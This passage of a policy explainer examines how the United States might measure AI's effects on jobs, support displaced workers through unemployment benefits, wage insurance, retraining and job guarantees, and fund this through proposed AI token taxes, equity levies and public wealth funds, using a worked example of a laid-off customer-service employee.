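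The hub has begun forming the partnerships. Of the six AI developers the paper suggested, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are on the list of founding partners, but Anthropic and xAI are not. LinkedIn and Indeed have also joined, but ADP, whose payroll records provided the data for the best-known American evidence on AI and young workers, has not.

Privacy limits how closely anyone can link the data. Suppose an AI company supplies a million conversations. Splitting them by six kinds of task, 50 states and five age groups gives 1,500 groups, with an average of about 670 conversations each. Using 800 occupations instead of the six kinds of task gives 200,000 groups, with an average of five. With groups that small, a rival firm might recognise whose conversations they were, so statisticians would have to merge or withhold many of the groups, which would remove much of the detail that economists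 most want.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard studied AI's economic effects using survey answers linked to official records, without needing anyone's chatbot conversations. The national statistics office could connect each person's answers to their pay without publishing either. GovAI's proposed questions for American workers could work similarly, although occasional surveys would be slower than a feed from an AI company, and people do not always remember accurately how much they use a chatbot.

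### Could economists use the same channels as safety testers?

Safety institutes can often examine a frontier model before its release. In the United States they do so mostly through voluntary agreements with developers, not through a legal power that labour ministries lack. A tester can learn a lot from one model in a few weeks without knowing anything about the developer's customers, whereas an economist needs records of what millions of customers do over many months after the release and has to combine them with information from employers.

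Developers also have less reason to help with economic measurement than with safety testing. A safety test may find a flaw that would have embarrassed the company later, whereas usage statistics could strengthen the case for taxing its product. Much of the confidential information also belongs to customers. A bank's contract for an AI service, for example, may prevent the developer from disclosing how much the bank uses it, or for what.

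Britain has gone furthest in joining the two kinds of work. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute had supported the Future of Work Unit. The government also modelled the AI Economics Institute on the AI Security Institute. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed a joint statement with the government promising to share insights about how people in Britain use AI, partly by building on data they already publish. They do not commit to any particular dataset.

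Pre-release access could still give economists some warning. A safety institute that has a model for 30 days could test it on real office tasks as well as on hacking, and tell the labour ministry which occupations to survey. The results would be a better guide to which occupations are exposed to AI than to which will have layoffs.

Statistics offices already have stronger powers than safety institutes to collect data on what happens afterwards. American firms are legally required to answer the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey, and GovAI's researchers want to add questions about AI spending to it. Officials who wilfully disclose confidential statistical records can go to prison for up to five years. Commercial secrecy is therefore a poor reason for a firm to withhold its AI spending from the Census Bureau, though it is a good reason not to publish figures for named firms.

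## How would people who lose work be supported?

Americans who lose their jobs, whether to AI or to anything else, apply to their state government for unemployment insurance. Most proposals for an AI transition would improve that insurance, top up the pay of people who take lower-paid jobs, pay people while they retrain, or have the government employ them. Members of Congress have introduced a series of bills on the subject, many centred on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Democrats introduced the four bills covered here, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

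Suppose a customer-service employee who earns $45,000 a year, or $865 a week, loses her job when her employer hands most of her work to AI. She looks for work for six months and then takes a job that pays $32,000. She loses $22,500 in pay during the search and $13,000 in each year after it. After two years in the new job, she has lost $48,500 in total.

### Longer and higher unemployment benefits

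Her benefits would depend heavily on where she lives. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Florida pays at most $275 a week for 12 weeks. She would get $3,300 there, compared with $11,250 in a state that replaced half her pay for 26 weeks. Kentucky and Iowa are among the states that have cut the number of weeks they pay benefits. The share of jobless Americans who receive benefits is near a record low.

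Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants federal minimum standards. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. At other times every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), the draft text of the bill, also raises the weekly amount. States would take the quarter in which a person earned most, pay 75% of those earnings and spread the sum over 13 weeks:

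$45,000 ÷ 4 × 75% ÷ 13 = $649 a week

States could cap the benefit, but not below two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage, so she would get the full $649 in any state where that average is at least $974. Over 26 weeks she would receive $16,875. If she were still out of work after a year in which unemployment was above the threshold, she would have received $33,750.

The new job pays only $615 a week, so she would lose $34 a week by taking it before her benefits ran out. Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon object to this sort of effect in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, arguing that such safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. State rules require claimants to look for work and accept a suitable offer, but officials often let people refuse a large pay cut at first. The objection is weaker at 8.5% unemployment, when there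 are few jobs to turn down, but the $649 benefit would also apply in ordinary times, when the objection is stronger.

Cash benefits also do not include health insurance, which many Americans get through their employer. Edwards (2026) points out that people who keep their old plan must pay the employer's share as well as their own. The average family plan cost $26,993 in 2025, according to the health research organisation KFF. That is about $2,250 a month, or four-fifths of what Wyden's bill would pay her. Edwards suggests enrolling people in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for those on low incomes, when they apply for unemployment benefits.

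Wyden's bill has two parts for people poorly served by ordinary benefits. A "jobseeker's allowance" would cover gig workers and others outside the insurance system, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). If it also covers people who have never held a job, it may matter more than the rest of the bill, because the clearest sign of AI's effect so far is that firms are hiring fewer young people. "Transition wages" would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake reports that this support could last 26 extra weeks, but also cites an account that says it could last up to two years.

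The committee still called the bill "draft legislation" when Wyden released it on 23 October 2026. Three other Democrats co-sponsor it, and Blake thinks it is unlikely to pass in a committee that Republicans control.

### Insurance against lower pay

Unemployment benefits stop when she starts the $32,000 job, although most of her losses are still to come. Wage insurance would pay her part of the difference between her old and new wages. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) calls the idea obscure but not new, and the United States has tried it within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Only workers aged 50 or over whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000 were eligible. They could get half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. On those terms she would receive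 $125 a week and reach the limit after 80 weeks.

| Scheme | Weekly payment | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's unemployment insurance | $275 | 12 weeks | $3,300 |
| A state that replaces half of pay | $433 | 26 weeks | $11,250 |
| Wyden's bill, six months out of work | $649 | 26 weeks | $16,875 |
| Wage insurance on the trade programme's terms | $125 | 80 weeks | $10,000 |
| Half of lost pay during the search, then half the pay gap | $433, then $125 | 26 weeks, then two years | $24,250 |

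With wage insurance topping up her pay, the new job brings in $740 a week, which is more than even Wyden's benefit. In a 2024 working paper, Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive tested whether people respond to this incentive by comparing displaced workers on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme paid for itself through extra taxes and lower spending on benefits. *Wage insurance* (2024), a summary of the research, concludes that the policy helps in ways unemployment insurance cannot.

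The result comes from people close to 50 who lost their jobs to trade, and may not hold for a 25-year-old in a call centre. A Canadian experiment in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, was less encouraging. It offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years, but had only a small effect on how quickly they found work. Employers might also offer lower wages if they know the government will cover part of a worker's loss in pay.

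Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has promoted insurance for displaced workers for two decades. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brainard, Warren and Litan, 2005) proposed wage insurance for workers hurt by any structural change, not only by trade. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) applies the idea to AI. The plan is a think tank proposal, not a bill.

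"Transition insurance" can also mean a package that supports someone throughout the move from an old job to a new one. The last row of the table shows an illustrative version, not Litan's formula, in which the government covers half of her loss at each stage, or $24,250 of the $48,500 she loses in total.

The cost of such a scheme would depend mostly on who qualifies. If a million people a year took pay cuts like hers and each received payments for two years, two million people would be receiving them at any time, and covering half of their lost pay would cost $13 billion a year. Limiting the scheme to people who had spent several years with one employer would reduce the cost and concentrate help on those with the most to lose, but it would also exclude many young people.

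### Does retraining work?

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest American precedent for retraining people after a technological shock. It began more than 60 years ago and failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Meyers and Besanko write in *Adjusting to Automation* that only 37% of the participants who received training found work in the occupation they had trained for.

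Researchers disagree about whether the programme helped those it reached. In a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, Peter Schochet and colleagues compared participants with similar people who claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. They found that participants were earning less than the comparison group four years later, and estimated a net cost to society of about $54,000 per participant. But people who sign up for years of retraining may have had worse prospects to begin with.

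Hyman avoided this problem in a 2018 study of 300,000 displaced workers. Some of the officials who decided which groups of workers qualified were more lenient than others, so approval depended partly on luck, which makes this better evidence than the earlier comparison. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who were turned down. But the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, so the training seems to have helped people through the transition without permanently raising their pay.

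*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Hyman, Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph, bears more directly on AI. It uses records of 1.6 million training spells in federal programmes between 2012 and 2023, and compares trainees with similar people who only got help with their job search. Training raised the earnings of people from highly exposed occupations, though by 25% less than for people from less exposed ones. Exposed workers who trained for occupations that use AI intensively gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. The customer-service employee would probably do better to learn broadly useful skills than to train as an AI specialist.

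Nearly all of the gains in that study came from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. That is a bad sign for retraining as a response to mass displacement. If a million people lost similar jobs at once, they would retrain in a labour market with more people competing for fewer vacancies.

Some programmes have done better by working with employers to train people for particular industries. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of these "sectoral" programmes and found that they raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. The programmes screen applicants first, which probably explains part of their success and makes them hard to expand quickly.

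Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, has introduced a bill with some of the same features. It would tax the AI industry to fund what one supporter describes as job training and "paid work that carries a credential" (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). In an apprenticeship, for example, a trainee earns a wage and finishes with a qualification that other employers recognise. The wage would reduce losses like the $10,000 or so that people gave up to retrain under the trade programme, and at least one employer is sure to want the skill. Such training would be hard to expand in a slump, when employers are least willing to take on trainees. Unions representing teachers and truck drivers back the bill, as does Erika McEntarfer, the former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whom Trump fired.

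### A guaranteed job

A job guarantee would support people who lose work without relying on private employers to hire them. Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, has reintroduced a resolution calling for locally run public jobs that pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Such a resolution states a goal and would not create jobs by itself.

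Full-time work at $25 an hour pays $52,000 a year. That is $20,000 more than the customer-service employee earns in her new job and $7,000 more than she earned in the one she lost, so she would have little reason to look for private work. Many people who still had jobs would also want to join the programme, since the median American hourly wage was $23.80 in May 2024. Supporters may welcome this, because private employers would have to raise pay to keep their staff. But a programme for displaced workers would then become a wage floor for about half the workforce, and it would cost far more.

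Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has introduced a narrower bill, the Ready to Work Act, which would fund temporary jobs for the country's 2 million long-term unemployed (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). Employing all of them full-time at Pressley's rate would cost $104 billion a year in wages alone. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues for a "mass employment program" funded by AI because he expects unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression.

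The best recent evidence on a job guarantee comes from Gramatneusiedl, a small Austrian town that in 2020 began offering a job to every resident who had been out of work for a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner compared 62 participants, using a lottery that decided who started earlier. The jobs improved participants' incomes, sense of security and social contacts, and long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply. But a town can find useful work for 62 people much more easily than a country can for 2 million.

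### Does it matter whether AI took the job?

GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* suggests exploring an "automation adjustment assistance" programme. If it followed the trade programme closely, officials would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Under the trade programme, they could at least check whether imports had risen or a factory had moved abroad. With AI, they would often have to rely on the employer's account, and no employer has yet told New York that automation contributed to a mass layoff. The customer-service employee could lose her support if her former manager blamed a reorganisation. Wyden's transition wages would face the same problem.

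The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against elaborate schemes designed only for AI.

A fairness argument supports the same conclusion. If AI replaces one call-centre worker and another loses their job because a rival company charges less, both still have rent to pay and neither is at fault. A defender of special treatment could reply that the public owes something to workers who lose their jobs to AI because the government actively promotes it, but the government also promotes trade and many other technologies.

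A better reason to treat people differently is that some losses last longer than others. A hotel worker laid off in a recession may get the same job back a year later, while someone whose occupation is shrinking may have to start again at lower pay. Wage insurance can direct help to the second worker without anyone having to determine whether AI caused the job loss, because it pays only people whose new job pays less than their old one.

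It is also hard to decide whom to insure. When American telephone companies automated their exchanges between 1920 and 1940, many of the operators already in the job were in lower-paid work or out of work a decade later. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the young women who would once have become operators mostly got other jobs. In the United States, AI seems so far to have hurt people entering the workforce more than those already in it. Wage insurance, like unemployment benefits, does little for a graduate who cannot find a first job.

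### If no comparable jobs remain

These schemes assume that the worker will eventually recover financially. But even the worker in the example, who finds a new job, will still earn $13,000 a year less than in her old one when the wage insurance ends. In the severe scenarios, in which machines can do nearly everything, retraining would only move people from one shrinking occupation to another.

In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes two tiers of support. If AI causes only a short-lived rise in unemployment, "AI Adjustment Insurance" would extend benefits and offer retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness is widespread and persistent, an income guarantee would take over, with less emphasis on getting people back to work. Marinescu expects such support to discourage work only slightly, and argues that this effect matters less when there are too few jobs.

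Timing the move to the second tier is difficult, again because a temporary shock and a lasting one can look alike at first. Moving too late would leave people competing for jobs that no longer exist, and moving too early could draw people out of work while employers still needed them.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner therefore particularly value policies that would work in different scenarios. Broader and more reliable unemployment insurance is a good candidate because it is useful in any recession and would let governments pay people during a severe transition while deciding what to do next. A large retraining programme is riskier because it helps only if there are jobs for the people who complete it.

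### What income support leaves out

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups the possible responses into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. In the ordinary sense of these words, a brake slows job losses, a steer pushes employers towards AI that makes workers more useful, a buffer replaces lost income, and a shift moves people into other work or changes how income reaches them. Unemployment benefits and wage insurance are buffers, while retraining and public jobs are closer to shifts. None of these four measures affects how many people lose their jobs or what employers use AI for.

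Wyden's bill does contain one modest measure to slow layoffs, a section on short-time compensation, under which employers cut hours instead of staff and unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost pay. Suppose AI reduces the work at a ten-person call centre by a fifth. The employer could dismiss two people or put all ten on a four-day week. At $45,000 a year, each would lose $173 a week in pay and receive $130, a fifth of the $649 weekly benefit. All ten would keep their jobs and each lose $43 a week. The scheme works well if demand recovers or the firm finds new work for its staff, but it only postpones the dismissals if AI takes over another fifth of the work every year.

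It is harder to design a benefit system that also influences how employers use AI. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would bring far more workers into contact with unions. Unions strengthened by this contact could bargain over how employers use AI before anyone needed the benefits. The proposal would also give opponents of unions a reason to vote against better unemployment insurance.

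## How would governments tax and share the gains from AI?

Supporting people who lose work costs money, and governments collect less tax on wages when fewer people work. Three bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would raise the money from technology companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants half of the shares in AI companies, Representative Greg Casar wants a small percentage of AI sales, and Senator Mark Kelly wants a mix of three taxes.

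### What the government loses when AI replaces a worker

Payroll taxes on wages bring in about a third of American federal revenue, and the income tax, most of which people pay on their wages, brings in about half. Income from capital is usually taxed at lower rates, so revenue can fall when AI moves income from workers to owners, even if total income stays the same.

How far it falls depends on what happens to the employer's profit. Suppose AI takes over the job of the customer-service employee who earned $45,000, and costs her employer $4,500 a year. The employer also stops paying its half of the payroll tax, so its profit rises by about $43,900. If she finds no other job, federal revenue changes roughly as follows:

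| Federal tax | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax, 15.3% of her wages | $6,900 | $0 |
| Her income tax | $3,200 | $0 |
| Corporate tax, 21% of the extra profit | $0 | $9,200 |
| Total | $10,100 | $9,200 |

The government loses only about $900 a year here, because corporate tax replaces most of the lost tax on wages. But the employer may pay less corporate tax by deducting past losses or moving the profit abroad. If competition forces the employer to cut its prices, the extra profit goes to customers as savings, which the federal government does not tax. Social Security and Medicare, the programmes for pensions and older people's health care, lose money in every case because payroll taxes fund them directly.

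The national forecasts are also less alarming than many supporters of AI taxes might expect. Gordon and Patel report in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that AI improved the federal budget in every scenario modelled by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner. Official projections have federal debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056, and AI would lower the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points. The largest reduction comes when workers lose their jobs and most of the gains go to people at the top, perhaps because they pay higher rates of income tax. Debt still rises in every scenario, but Gordon and Patel report that taxing those gains at ordinary rates would bring it below today's level.

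The danger to revenue is greater if work largely disappears. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for research on token taxes, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from labour:

Maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − *α*) / [1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)]

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5, a tax on labour can raise at most 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, but only 18% when they receive 20%. American governments at all levels collect about a quarter of GDP in tax, so in the second case a labour tax alone could not replace what they collect now.

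### Three bills in Congress

| | Sanders | Casar | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | New shares equal to half of the enlarged company | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and "excess profits" |
| Who pays | Companies with AI sales above $200 million a year | Large developers and sellers of AI models | The largest technology companies |
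| Use of the money | Payments to the public, health care, education and housing | Public jobs | Training, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits |
| Who runs it | A commission of seven | A new agency in the Labor Department | A council of AI experts, including some from labour and education |
| Status | Introduced 18 June 2026 | Introduced 6 August 2026 | Introduced 24 September 2026 |

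Sanders, an independent from Vermont, calls his proposal a one-time tax on stock, which he considers "far more valuable" than profits (Thomson Reuters, *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*). A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the government, so someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns pay for dividends or public services.

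The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover chatbot developers as well as companies that make chips for AI data centres, run the data centres or build advanced robots. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, and only the separated AI company would have to hand over shares. If a company handed over too few, the government's stake in it would rise to 60%.

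The president would appoint the seven commissioners from lists submitted by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's finances. Sanders wants the public to share in the profits and to be able to stop AI developments that would harm it. Sharing in the profits would give the government a financial interest in companies it regulates.

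Casar's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would take much less from the companies. It would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes, which developers already use to bill large customers. The rates start at 2% and 3% when unemployment is 5% or lower and increase as unemployment rises, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* reports that the bill's measure of unemployment includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there are no jobs. This measure would therefore miss fewer people than the usual rate.

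Casar would make companies pay the higher of the two amounts so that they can't avoid the tax by redefining a token. In practice, the tax would mostly be on revenue. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million based on revenue, and the token measure would yield more only if its tokens were worth over $15 billion. That might happen if the company processed huge numbers of tokens for free users of its chatbot.

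The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and charities to hire people for work such as child care and house building. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. At first, the tax would pay for few of these jobs. If companies sold $100 billion of taxable AI services a year, the 3% tax would raise $3 billion, enough to pay about 58,000 people full-time at $25 an hour, not counting benefits. Three other Democrats have co-sponsored the bill.

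Kelly's bill would draw on several sources of money. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that the fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time, and would replace at least 75% of a person's pay for 26 weeks. Taxing advertising would give the fund revenue that doesn't depend on AI making a profit, but the tax would fall partly on an older business. Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes might raise. Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor in late September.

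Other members of Congress would tax the data centres that run AI. A bill by Representative Andrea Salinas would charge larger data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also tie its funding to AI infrastructure and avoid taxing AI use directly. Such taxes are easy to collect because data centres are hard to hide, but companies can avoid them by building new data centres in other countries.

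### Why a token tax should be a percentage

A government could tax AI use at a fixed amount per million tokens or at a percentage of the price. Both taxes can start at the same amount per token, but the percentage tax will then fall as AI gets cheaper, while the fixed tax stays the same.

| Price of a million tokens | Fixed tax | Fixed tax as a share of the price | 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | 10% | $1 |
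| $1 | $1 | 100% | 10 cents |
| 10 cents | $1 | 1,000% | 1 cent |

After two tenfold price cuts, something that costs 10 cents before tax would cost customers $1.10 with the fixed tax, but 11 cents with the percentage tax. A fixed tax would also favour expensive models over cheap ones. Casar's bill and the design by Irwin and colleagues both use percentages. Kelly's tax on AI use is based on the amount of data that models generate, so it has the same problem as a fixed tax unless its rate falls along with prices.

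A percentage tax also has a weakness, because its revenue depends on how much people spend on AI rather than how much work the AI does. If prices fall tenfold and use rises fivefold, revenue halves. The AI that replaced the customer-service employee costs $4,500 a year, so Casar's 3% tax would raise $135. Replacing the $6,900 in payroll tax would take a rate of about 153%.

### Tokens, profits, shares or capital gains?

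Casar said he does not simply tax profits because they might have nothing to do with AI, whereas an AI tax would grow as AI displaced workers, according to an interview quoted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post. AI companies' sales would grow in this way, but much of the gain could go to the companies that use AI to replace staff. In the customer-service example, the AI company receives $4,500 and the employer keeps almost ten times as much. The Sanders and Casar taxes mostly miss the employer, while a tax on all corporate profits reaches both companies.

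But companies can easily move profits between countries. Suppose an AI company earns $1 billion from British customers and has few costs in Britain. Its British subsidiary pays $900 million to an affiliate in a low-tax country for the right to use the model, which leaves $100 million of profit in Britain. At Britain's 25% rate, the company pays $25 million instead of $250 million. A tax on sales would apply to the whole $1 billion because it ignores the payment between affiliates. Governments have tried for years to agree on how to tax multinational companies, and the tax lawyer Xavier Oberson expects a global tax on AI to take many years too, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

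An excess profits tax applies only to earnings above a normal return. If investors put in $50 billion and need 10% a year, the first $5 billion of profit each year is exempt and the government taxes the rest. In theory this does not discourage investment, since investors still get the return they need. Gordon and Patel warn that such windfalls are hard to tax and that substantial revenue may be years away. Many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

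Capital gains are probably a larger source of revenue, because much of the new wealth comes from rising share prices. Americans pay tax on a gain only when they sell. A founder whose shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion can borrow against them and leave them to his children, who can sell them without paying tax on the $999 million gained in his lifetime. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, wants the government to tax these gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs, Leddy reports. This tax would reach the owners of any company that profits from AI, without officials having to define AI. But shares in private companies would be hard to value every year, and investors may not have the cash to pay the tax.

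A tax on automated labour, or robot tax, is meant to tax machines about as much as the people they replace. One version charges employers after layoffs caused by automation, and another denies them a tax deduction for the machines. Both require officials to know which machines replaced people. That is hard to tell at the translation firm, where AI writes the drafts that four translators used to write but also helps the other six work faster. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ledger that would estimate, task by task, how much value came from people, software, robots and data. The employer would have to keep detailed records of its work, and the estimates would cause constant disputes.

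### Models abroad and models at home

A token tax is easiest to collect when one company sells access to a model and another company's data centre runs it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that the data centre count the tokens and report them to the tax authority. The authority would first check the developer's figures from the outside. If that failed, it would base the tax on average use for that kind of model, and if that failed too, auditors would examine the system itself.

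Foreign sellers are a manageable problem, since many countries already make them register and collect sales tax on digital services. It is much harder to tax a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, because nobody sells it any tokens and no outside data centre counts them. Irwin and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. The higher the tax, the more companies would run models this way, because saving 50% might justify buying the necessary chips, whereas saving 3% hardly would.

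Rep. Greg Casar's bill would charge the company that runs such a model if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An official would have to establish why the company used the model, and New York's layoff notices suggest that employers will rarely disclose this voluntarily.

Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final sales to consumers and exempt sales between businesses. This protects companies that build new products on AI models. But the translation firm could then replace four people without paying any token tax, so the design does little to remove the tax advantage of machines over workers.

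### Who ends up paying

The company that pays a tax may not be the one that bears its cost. Economists call the way that cost is divided the tax's incidence.

A developer that charges $100 for a service that costs it $98 to provide can't absorb a $3 tax for long, so its customers would pay most of it through higher prices. If the service costs $20 to provide, the developer can absorb more of the tax, and is more likely to do so if customers could switch to an untaxed alternative. Business customers can pass their share on to their own customers. As Gordon and Patel point out, a token tax falls on every user, including a translator who uses AI to do her own job better.

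Sanders's tax, by contrast, would add nothing to the cost of serving a customer, so companies would have little reason to raise their prices. Existing shareholders, including pension funds and employees who own shares, would bear the tax, losing half of the company's value on the first day.

The "one-time" tax would also fall on future investment, because it applies again whenever a company issues more shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first payment, and the fund owns half of it. The company needs $10 billion for data centres, so it sells new shares to investors and has to give the fund the same number free. If the data centres are worth what they cost, the company is now worth $110 billion. The new investors hold $10 billion of that and the fund $55 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. An established company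 could borrow or reinvest its profits instead, but a young one often depends on selling shares. The same rule applies when a company pays its staff in shares.

Critics quoted by The Center Square say the bill would drive AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would treat a company that moves as American if its old shareholders still own more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business remain in the United States. But it exempts companies with substantial operations in their new home country, and it could not stop someone from starting a new AI company elsewhere.

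### What a public wealth fund could pay

A fund can pay out only what its investments earn, after inflation, if it is to keep its value. With a payout of 4% and about 270 million American adults, the sum for a $1 trillion fund is:

$1 trillion × 4% ÷ 270 million = $148 a year each

| Size of fund | Annual payout at 4% | Per adult |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $40 billion | $148 |
| $7 trillion | $280 billion | $1,037 |
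| $81 trillion | $3.24 trillion | $12,000 |

A basic income of $1,000 a month would therefore require a fund of $81 trillion. Building a large fund from modest taxes is also slow. If the government saved $3 billion a year and earned 4% after inflation, it would need about 68 years to reach $1 trillion.

Taking shares is much faster. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, puts the fund's expected size at $7 trillion, and the bill sets the annual payout at 5%. That would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each of some 340 million Americans, including children. This matches Sanders's own estimate.

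It would be hard for the fund to raise the cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares. The money would therefore have to come from dividends. If the fund's half of the companies were worth $7 trillion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends, or 5% of their total value of $14 trillion, for the fund to receive $350 billion. If they paid 1% instead, each American would get about $200 a year. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. The commissioners could push for higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest.

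Alaska and Norway already run public funds that they built from oil.

| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Oil royalties | Oil taxes and the state's own oil holdings | Shares in AI companies |
| Size | Over $89 billion | About $2 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Per resident | $120,000 | $360,000 | $20,000 |
| Investments | Spread widely | Spread widely, all outside Norway | AI companies |
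| Annual payout | 5% | About 3% | 5% |
| Use | Dividends and state services | The national budget | Payments to the public and public services |

Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025, even though the fund was worth over $89 billion, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. A 5% payout from a fund of that size comes to about $6,000 per resident, but state politicians decide how to divide it, and most of it now pays for public services. An American who relied on an AI dividend to pay the rent would face the same uncertainty. Norway pays no dividend, which avoids arguments over how large it should be. Its government spends the money through the ordinary budget, which covers health care, pensions and all other public spending.

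Both funds have far more money per resident than Sanders's would, because they share large oil revenues among small populations. Norway can also tax oil companies' profits at 78% because a company that wants Norwegian oil has to operate there, while an AI developer can train its next model in another country.

Norway invests abroad partly so that its fund does not depend on the industry and the economy that pay for it. Sanders's fund would depend on the AI companies that pay for it. If AI disappointed and those companies lost half their value, the fund would fall from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion. But it would probably do best if AI companies took over a great deal of work, which is when people would most need the money. A fund that held shares in every industry would be safer, and it would also own part of the employers that profit from using AI.

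A government could start with smaller stakes. Syed and colleagues suggest that companies hand over between 1% and 5% of their equity in return for major public research grants, computing power or contracts, so the stake would be payment for public help rather than a tax. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, and President Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". In *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025) prefer to help people build their own savings. In countries where households already save a lot, they would let people withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early if the government declared a long unemployment crisis. People would control their own money, but those who most need savings usually find it hardest to save.

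### Should governments tax automation at all?

The best economic argument for taxing automation is that existing taxes encourage too much of it. Suppose a worker would do a task for $100 and a machine would do it for $110. If the government adds a 25% tax to the cost of the worker and 5% to the cost of the machine, the employer would pay $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the machine, and so buys the machine. The task then uses $10 more of society's resources than necessary. Acemoglu and colleagues find that American taxes encourage this kind of automation. Equal tax rates would remove the incentive without stopping useful automation, because employers would still buy a machine that did the task for $60.

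Other models start from what happens to workers. Beraja and Zorzi study displaced workers who need time to find new work and cannot borrow enough to live on meanwhile. Employers ignore this hardship when they automate, so a tax that slows automation can make the economy work better. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a robot tax is justified during a transition, while displaced workers cannot easily change occupation. Thümmel finds that it is best to subsidise robots when they are new and expensive, and to tax them once they are cheap enough to widen inequality.

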